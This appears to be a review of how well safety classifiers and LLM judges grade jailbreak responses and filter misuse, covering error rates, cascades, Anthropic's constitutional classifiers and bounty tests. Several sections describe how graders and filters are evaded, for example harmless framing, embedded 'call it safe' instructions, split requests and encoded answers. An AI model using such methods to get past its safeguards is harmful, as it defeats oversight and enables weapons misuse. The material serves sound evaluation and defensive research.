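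The four graders that the paper calls "judges" are all fine-tuned, specialised models. One is the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to decide whether a response carries out a given harmful request.

| Grader | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, news | Miss rate, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
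| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The story style caused the HarmBench classifier to miss 12 more of the 50 harmful responses, a rise of 24 percentage points, and caused WildGuard to miss only five more. Bullet points made little difference to any grader's miss rate.

The three graders that missed more harm in stories also flagged fewer harmless stories. They may have given every story a lower harm score, in which case a lower threshold for fiction would catch some of the harm they missed. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly in the other direction, so a narrative style doesn't mislead every specialised system. But many jailbreak prompts ask for fiction, and a grader that misses harm in stories would understate how often those prompts work.

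### New attacks, models and topics together

Schwinn and colleagues studied distribution shifts in the attack, the model under attack and the topic at the same time. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. They sent the requests both unaltered and with four attack methods. GCG adds machine-optimised text to a request, and GCG-REINFORCE does the same with feedback from a grader. Best-of-N tries many slightly altered copies, and PAIR uses a second language model to revise the prompt.

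People then rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and obtained the rest through Labelbox, a data-labelling company. When they reviewed 90 of those assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

The main test used 2,746 responses, selected so that each combination of attack and model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four graders averaged 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to one of its captions. The HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests, and on 58% of the larger Gemma's responses to the same kind of request.

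Accuracy also depended on the topic of the request. On the 41 requests that were easiest to grade, average accuracy was 70%, though the researchers selected those requests using the graders' accuracy. Changing thresholds wouldn't have helped much. For JailJudge, another fine-tuned grader, the AUC on Llama 3.1 8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and random scoring would give 0.5. Taking a vote wouldn't have fixed this either, because on some requests almost all the graders gave the same wrong verdict.

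### How far the coin-flip result reaches

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that language-model judges do only slightly better than chance when researchers use them to measure attacks. But they tested only models fine-tuned for this kind of work (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3), so the study doesn't show that a prompted frontier model would fail in the same way.

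The responses were also unusually hard to grade. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only those that the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any decent grader gets right. StrongREJECT had misclassified every harmless response that remained, so it's not surprising that other graders misclassified many of them too.

If 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals and 100 are hard to judge, a grader that gets all the refusals right and guesses on the rest would be 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the hard cases. The coin-flip figure is closer to a measure of accuracy on the hard cases. It matters because those cases largely determine the attack success rate, but we shouldn't expect accuracy to be that low across all responses.

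The selection also makes it hard to attribute the graders' errors to the attacks. Some of the Llama 3.1 8B responses that were hardest to grade came from plain requests with no attack. If unfamiliar attacks were the main problem, we would expect responses to plain requests to be among the easiest to grade.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also reports that ratings became less common from 1 to 5, which fits a mostly harmless set. With the percentages corrected, only about 22% of the responses StrongREJECT flagged were harmful according to the human labels, rather than 78%.

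This can be consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that both versions of StrongREJECT had almost no bias compared with human scores. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and most attempts fail. When harm is that rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

Studies usually count a request as broken if the grader flags any response to it. With a false-alarm rate *f* and *n* harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is

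1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*,

if the errors are independent. At *f* = 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts. An attack can therefore appear to succeed just by trying often enough.

To correct for false positives, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the grader's precision. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction may understate the success of attacks that make many attempts. If one flag in five is right and errors are independent, ten flagged responses to the same request have an 89% chance of including at least one real success. The researchers similarly recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request before counting the attack as successful.

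### Prompted judges grading responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small prompted judges on 596 human-labelled responses. The false-alarm rates and attack success rates in the table are calculated from the precision, recall and counts that Gao reports.

| Grader | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Attack success rate |
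|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini as judge | 35% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 83% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B as judge | 94% | 1% | 3% |

The same responses give an attack success rate of 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. The judges erred mostly by missing harm, and the specialist mostly by raising false alarms. The comparison favours the specialist, because the responses come from the set that its developers used to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the judges' prompt, and the judges are small, older models.

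Gao recommends the same correction as Schwinn and colleagues, which works for the HarmBench classifier: 53% × 0.835 is about 44%. It does nothing useful for a judge that misses most of the harm. To correct for both kinds of error, we also have to divide by recall:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

For Qwen2.5 7B, this gives 8.4% × 0.940 / 0.174, or about 45%. The match is guaranteed here because Gao measured precision and recall on the same responses. Both could be very different on a new attack, so researchers would need new human labels.

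Bin Safi (2026) reports in *The Missing Compliance Class* that larger judges do much better. Eight prompted models sorted 900 responses from Qwen2.5 7B into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Three judges with eight or nine billion parameters labelled between 1.0% and 7.1% of the responses as compliance. The other five labelled between 12.2% and 24.8% as compliance, with Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%.

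The judges also labelled a second set of 900 responses, generated by Gemma 3 12B. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of them as compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 19.9% as compliance. Llama still agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of these responses, because most were obvious refusals. A researcher who checked only overall agreement might have chosen Llama as the judge and then declared Gemma safe.

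The small judges labelled most of the compliant responses as evasion. Their instructions defined evasion partly as deflecting into fiction or an educational overview, and many of the harmful answers took those forms. Bin Safi suspects the judges matched the form and overlooked the content, but didn't test whether a yes-or-no question or written reasoning would fix this.

Even the larger judges may miss some harm. People labelled about 100 responses from the first set and 90 from the second. After weighting to represent the full sets, their labels gave compliance rates of 27% and 28%, respectively. Those samples are too small to rank the best judges.

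Current judges seem fairly reliable on text that isn't meant to mislead. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences. On a seven-point scale, the judges' average ratings differed from people's by 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective. Part of Perspective's gap may come from converting its score, which doesn't measure severity, to a seven-point scale. The choice of model affected the ratings more than the wording of the prompt or the scale did.

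### Splitting the question into parts

A grader can also answer several narrow questions instead of giving a single verdict. In Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), *JADES*, a language model turns the harmful request into at most five sub-questions and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It removes irrelevant sentences from the response, matches the remaining ones to the sub-questions, and scores each answer on five levels from 0 to 1. The overall score is

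*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ*,

where *w* is the weight of a sub-question and *s* is the score of its answer. A score above 0.25 counts as at least a partial success, and 0.75 or more as a full one.

Suppose someone asks how to forge a concert ticket. JADES might split the request into sub-questions about materials (weight 0.3), copying the design (0.3) and getting past the check at the door (0.4). A response that cheerfully promises to help, but only recommends "suitable paper" and then talks about the band, might score 0.25, 0 and 0. The total is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, so the attempt failed. The promise of help could sway a judge asked for one overall verdict, but in JADES it can't make up for the missing answers.

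StrongREJECT first checks whether the chatbot refused, scores any refusal as zero, and then rates how specific and convincing the response is.

Mu compared six graders on two sets with human labels. On the first, JailbreakQR, which has 400 responses, JADES was 92.3% accurate, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. Two graders that ask a prompted model for a single overall verdict did noticeably worse. All the prompted graders used the same version of Qwen3.8-27B, modified to refuse less often, so the differences between them come from the procedure, not the model.

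The second set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses and no outright refusals. JADES was 95.2% accurate on it, and a single-verdict prompt from JailbreakBench was 85.5%. Only 73 of the responses were successful jailbreaks, so a program that flagged nothing would be right 78% of the time. The reported scores imply that JADES made 16 errors and the single-verdict prompt made 48, including 30 false alarms.

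JADES may have had an advantage on JailbreakQR, because its developers created that set. They reported 98.5% accuracy there, well above the 92.3% Mu found with a different model. But JADES also led on JailMeter-Eva, which comes from the developers of a rival grader. On JailbreakQR, JADES beat StrongREJECT by only 11 responses, and StrongREJECT beat the much older HarmBench classifier by just five. Splitting the question evidently helps a prompted judge, but the resulting judge is only modestly better than a good specialist.

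The grading method can change how dangerous an attack looks. Chu and colleagues used JADES to regrade an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its success rate fell from a reported figure above 93% to 69%. For every attack they tested, at most a quarter of the successes were complete answers.

Davis and colleagues use a grader that reads the response first and works out which request it would answer. The grader then checks whether this reconstructed request or a similar decoy is closer to the original request, or whether neither matches. With a plain yes-or-no prompt, one attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 88% across three judge models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. With the reconstruction method, the rate ranged from 36% to 48%. The 82-point gap overstates how much the judges disagree, because each judge also took part in running the attack and so graded different responses.

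The reconstruction method almost never mistook a refusal for a success, but it missed many real successes, especially when the response gave too little information to identify the request. The study also shows that a good procedure can't fully compensate for a weak model. When the same small judges used StrongREJECT's instructions, they often gave refusals a positive score instead of the required zero.

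### Convincing answers that are wrong

Wu and colleagues collected 154 responses in which a model deliberately gave a wrong answer that sounded harmful. By their standard, none should count as a success. They also took 137 harmless how-to guides from wikiHow and changed the order of the steps. Some of the new orders still worked, and a good grader should change its verdict only for those that didn't. All the graders used Gemini 3 Flash.

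| Grader | Wrong answers counted as successes | Verdicts changed, unworkable order | Verdicts changed, workable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 57.8% | 71.9% | 26.6% |
| Single verdict with web search | 57.1% | 81.7% | 13.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 61.0% | 9.6% |

The graders that did best in Mu's comparison did worst here. JADES checks whether each sub-question gets an answer, and a false answer can meet that test as well as a true one. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing text, and a good lie is both. Splitting the question therefore helps to recognise empty answers, but not wrong ones, unless one of the parts is whether the answer is correct.

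SEAV, the researchers' own grader, breaks a response into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks their order. It accepted 42% of the 154 answers presumed wrong. On the reordered guides, the grader that gave a single verdict with web search separated workable from unworkable orders at least as well as SEAV, though it had accepted only 60 of the original guides, compared with SEAV's 136. Nobody confirmed that each of the 154 answers was wrong, so some of the apparent errors may be correct verdicts on answers that would have worked.

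Fact-checking made no useful difference to JADES in this test. Chu and colleagues reported that fact-checking raised accuracy by more than ten points, to 97%, but their 50 questions came with reference answers from Wikipedia. The wrong answers in the newer test may have contained errors that are harder to look up.

Judges mark answers much more accurately when they are given the correct one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten models difficult exam questions with verified answers and asked whether another model's answers were right. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, although their own agreement determined most of the labels, which favours them. Jailbreak test sets rarely include reference answers, so the grader has to know the subject well enough to spot a mistake.

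### Responses written to fool the grader

An attacker can also target the grader directly. Gao added harmless framing to responses that each grader had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. At least one version got past the three small judges in 57% to 100% of cases, but past the HarmBench classifier in only 3.4%. Two annotators checked 80 of the responses that had changed a verdict and, after resolving five disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful. An attack that used the classifier's published weights was far more effective against it, succeeding in 21 of 30 cases.

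Fine-tuned graders can still miss harmful text that is framed as harmless. In a similar test by Eiras and colleagues, such framing raised WildGuard's miss rate from 2% to 100% and Llama Guard 3's from 4% to 28%. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four graders on the original responses, so a good score on ordinary text is weak evidence that a grader will handle misleading text well.

Eiras and colleagues suggest that general-purpose judges may be even easier to fool, but their evidence is thin. They tested only one such judge, an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to evaluate text in general. When a response contained an instruction to call it safe, the model missed 90% of harmful responses and flagged 90% of harmless ones. A judge that followed the instruction would have flagged almost nothing. The model may have reversed the two labels, or the researchers' software may have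 parsed its answers incorrectly.

In *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), seven frontier models used as moderators let through between 73% and 89% of harmful Chinese-language texts after the texts had been repeatedly revised to evade them.

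## How can specialised systems and judges be combined, and what does it cost?

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 900 of them. If the filter also flags 5% of the harmless prompts, as Llama Guard 3 did in Hu's test, it raises 49,950 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Catching all 1,000 harmful prompts would still leave about 98% of the flags wrong, so lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more.

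| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 0.38% | 3,796 | 19% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 64% |

The two lower rates correspond to figures that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published for its own filters. Many of the benchmarks in the earlier comparisons contain too few harmless texts to measure rates this low. With 100 harmless texts, for example, the smallest false-alarm rate above zero is 1%.

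### Speed and running costs

An operator could run a strong judge on every prompt, but a small classifier is faster and usually cheaper. Stepanov and Smechov timed their own Opir classifiers and several guard models on texts of 1,024 tokens. The last column gives the average macro F1 over 12 safety tests.

| System | Median time per text (ms) | Texts per second | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
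| Opir-edge | 9 | 499 | 0.624 |
| Opir-multitask-large | 26 | 51 | 0.804 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 72 | 81 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91 | 65 | 0.746 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 98 | 62 | 0.806 |
| WildGuard 7B | 243 | 29 | 0.765 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 309 | 24 | 0.790 |

The larger Opir model scored almost the same as Nemotron in about a quarter of the time. But Opir's training data included parts of Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard, which supply four of the 12 tests. On the other eight, Nemotron averaged 0.79 and Opir 0.76.

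A shorter delay doesn't always mean a lower cost. Nemotron processed more texts per second than the larger Opir model, probably because the software that runs it handles several texts at once. At these rates, a million texts would take Nemotron about four and a half hours and Opir about five and a half. Opir's shorter delay helps a user waiting for a reply, but not an operator checking a backlog of old posts.

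Opir-edge would finish the million texts in 33 minutes, but it's much less accurate. Its macro F1 on ToxicChat's jailbreak labels was 0.04, while a program that flagged nothing would score about 0.5. Its developers built it only to separate safe texts from unsafe ones, not to detect jailbreaks.

Stepanov and Smechov didn't time any judges. A judge should take about as long as a guard model of the same size, and *JudgeRail* reports a consistent figure of about 0.1 seconds for one-token verdicts. A judge takes longer if it has to process a long policy with each text or write out its reasoning before its verdict.

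### A cheap filter in front of a stronger one

Staged filtering, also called a cascade, uses a compute-heavy model only for doubtful cases. A classifier that needs little compute first checks every text, with its threshold for flagging set low so that it misses little harmful content. It clears most texts immediately and sends the rest to a stronger model, which can be a guard model or a judge. A fairly high false-alarm rate is acceptable in the first stage because a flag only triggers a second check.

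Suppose the first stage catches 98% of the 1,000 harmful prompts and flags 10% of the harmless ones. The second stage then checks about 101,000 prompts instead of a million. If it catches 92% of the harmful prompts it receives and flags 4% of the harmless ones, the whole system catches 902 harmful prompts and raises about 4,000 false alarms.

The average cost per text is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of texts that the first stage escalates. If the first stage costs a hundredth as much as the second and escalates 10%, the system costs 11% as much as running the second stage on everything.

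The second stage can't recover anything that the first one misses. Qwen3Guard caught only about a third of the new harmful prompts in Young's study, so a system that used it as the first stage at the same threshold could catch no more than about a third of such prompts. The example above may also understate false alarms. The harmless texts that reach the second stage are the ones that look most harmful, so its error rate on them will probably be higher than on ordinary traffic.

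The first stage can also look for a topic instead of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect whether content concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and runs a more compute-intensive check only if it does. A topic filter doesn't have to infer the user's intent, but it also escalates harmless content on the subject, such as biology homework.

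Operators can also run several strong models on each text and combine their votes, as the BELLS researchers did with three judges, but that multiplies the cost.

### Classifiers trained from a rulebook

A general-purpose model can also help to train a specialised one. Anthropic used this approach for its constitutional classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

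1. The developers write a rulebook, or constitution, in ordinary language. It lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training generates prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless responses.
3. The developers multiply these examples through translation, paraphrase and imitation of known jailbreak styles. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
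4. They fine-tune language models on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless texts.

This produces two classifiers, one that checks the prompt and one that checks the response as the chatbot generates it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and stops the chatbot if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Constitutional classifiers are guard models in the sense used here, because Anthropic trains them for moderation. But they start as general-purpose models, another general-purpose model writes most of their training examples, and their policy is a text that anyone can read, like a judge's prompt. The main practical difference from a judge is that a rule change takes effect only after new examples and more training. Sharma and colleagues chose fine-tuning over prompting because it let them fix weaknesses systematically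 and use smaller models.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so it was far too strict to use.

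The next version was much more practical. It covered only chemical weapons and was based on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it cut the success rate of about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which isn't statistically significant. It was larger for questions about chemistry, and it also depends on how much the rulebook covers. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rulebook, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%. In the example of a million prompts, that rate would produce over 17,000 false alarms, and only about 5% of the flags would be correct.

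Sharma and colleagues also compared the chemical weapons classifiers with three judges based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first judge had only instructions, the second wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the third had 32 examples in its prompt. The classifiers let through the fewest jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least.

This is good evidence that a specialised system with a narrow task and plenty of training data can beat a judge based on a stronger model. The comparison may favour the classifiers somewhat, because the researchers used their own jailbreak dataset to choose the classifiers' thresholds.

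### What outside testers found

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. The classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on this in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

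The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them after an attack. But a few hundred people needed only a week to find a method that worked on every question, so a 4.4% success rate for machine-generated attacks is weak evidence of what a persistent person can do.

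Further tests exposed two weaknesses in this design. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces scattered across a longer text. Others made the chatbot disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only next to the prompt, which the response classifier didn't receive. Such attacks also leave the attacker with a less accurate chatbot. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

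### The 2026 versions

Cunningham and colleagues changed the design in three steps. They first replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together. They then added a smaller exchange classifier as a first stage. Finally, they replaced that smaller classifier with a probe.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes the chatbot's own activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, much like the word-weight classifier in the example about disabled children. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate model with four billion parameters.

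Training a probe to flag harm partway through a response is difficult because each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat that paragraph as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the places where the probe's harm score was highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word wouldn't trigger a flag.

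The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it drew answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
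| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Much of the saving follows from the cost formula. In the third design, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. In the fourth, the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055, or one eighth of the third design's figure. Staging accounts for less of the saving between the second and third designs, because the third also uses a newer and more efficient model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

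For escalated texts, the final score combines both stages:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier),

where each *z* is a log-odds score and positive values point towards harm. If the probe gives 1.0 and the classifier gives −3.0, the result is −0.8, a probability of harm of about 31%. Combining them worked better than either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes. On one set of recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe improved the small classifier more than a second external classifier did.

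The evidence that the final design resists attacks better than the third is weak, since the final design had one serious jailbreak and the third had five. Luck could also explain why the final design did better than the first. At the first design's rate, we would expect about four serious jailbreaks in the final design's 198,000 attempts, with roughly a one in nine chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first, which is better evidence that reading the prompt and response together helps. The questions, rewards and guarded models also differed between some of the tests.

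The final design refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the first design in the table, which is a later implementation of the original system. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87% because it compares the final design with the original system's rate of 0.38%. The two middle designs refused even less than the final one.

A rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million prompts, fewer than the 900 harmful prompts that the filter caught in the opening example. Either requests for help with these weapons make up less than one in 1,000 prompts to Claude, which seems likely, or the classifiers miss many of them. The 64% precision in the first table is therefore not an estimate for Claude. The low rate also covers only a narrow group of harms, and a filter that also had to cover harassment, fraud and self-harm would probably flag many more prompts.

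No tester in Anthropic's reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third or fourth design. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't report a similar result for the fourth design, but the experts may not have tested it as thoroughly.

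### Sending uncertain cases to people

An operator can let a judge decide the cases it is most confident about and send the rest to human reviewers. Hu simulated this by removing the least confident half of each judge's verdicts. Gemma 2's error rate on the remaining texts fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, and Qwen2.5 32B's fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo 2's fell only from about 32% to 24.7%, because many of its errors were among its more confident verdicts.

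All the open judges in Hu's test were overconfident, but this doesn't affect the choice of what to review, which depends only on the order of the confidence scores. The probabilities a judge assigned to its two possible answers predicted its errors better than the confidence rating it generated when prompted.

Having people review half of all texts is unrealistic on a busy service. If each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing half of a million prompts would take more than 4,000 hours. Reviewing only the flagged prompts in the opening example would take about 424 hours at a 5% false-alarm rate and 39 hours at 0.38%. But reviewing flagged prompts can correct only false alarms, so an operator who wants to find misses also has to review a sample of unflagged ones.

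Human review suits forum posts better than chatbot prompts, because a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds. For chatbots, it is mainly useful afterwards, for investigating accounts and finding new kinds of attack. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness.

### Retraining on new attacks

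With a rulebook and synthetic data, developers can respond to a new attack before they have collected thousands of real examples. They can describe the attack to a language model, have it generate variants, and retrain the classifier on them. They should also add harmless prompts in the same style, or the classifier may learn to flag the style itself, as some jailbreak detectors in BELLS apparently did.

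Sharma and colleagues report that they could adapt their classifiers quickly this way when they noticed weaknesses during development. They don't measure how much each update helped, or whether it made the classifiers worse at detecting older attacks. Piet and colleagues' detector was retrained every week but still missed most attacks of two new types.

Some weaknesses also require a different design. A response classifier that never receives the prompt can't be trained to decode an answer that makes sense only alongside that prompt. Anthropic had trained its prompt classifier to block attempts to set up such codes, but attackers still got past it, and Anthropic eventually solved the problem with the exchange classifier.

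### Adjusting how strict a system is

Two platforms can agree on which kinds of content are harmful but differ on how severe it must be before they remove it. A children's forum might remove mild insults that a news site would leave up. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *FlexGuard* and found that moderation systems that did well at one level of strictness could do much worse at another.

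Ding and colleagues' own guard model, FlexGuard, outputs a risk score that is meant to rise with the severity of the harm. An operator sets the threshold to match the desired strictness and can change it later without retraining the model. They report that FlexGuard was more accurate than other systems and more consistent across levels of strictness.

Most specialised systems already let operators adjust a threshold, but their scores, like Perspective's, don't necessarily measure severity. Lowering the threshold may catch more texts that the system is unsure about rather than more mildly harmful ones.

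A single severity score still can't express every difference between policies. If one site allows swearing but forbids medical advice, and another does the opposite, neither is stricter overall. Each site needs separate scores for each category, or a model that takes its policy as input.

### Anthropic's paused releases

Misuse filters now affect when Anthropic releases its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei describes the company's voluntary safety measures, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He writes that these classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

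The pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), that delay was mainly meant to secure the company's model files against theft and improve the new model's alignment.

Amodei doesn't say whether the pause happened because the classifiers missed too much or flagged too much. Either could delay a release, but misses become more serious as models improve, because a successful jailbreak gives the attacker more capable help. In Hu's cost formula, this raises *λ*, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm, so a miss rate acceptable for one model can be too high for its successor.
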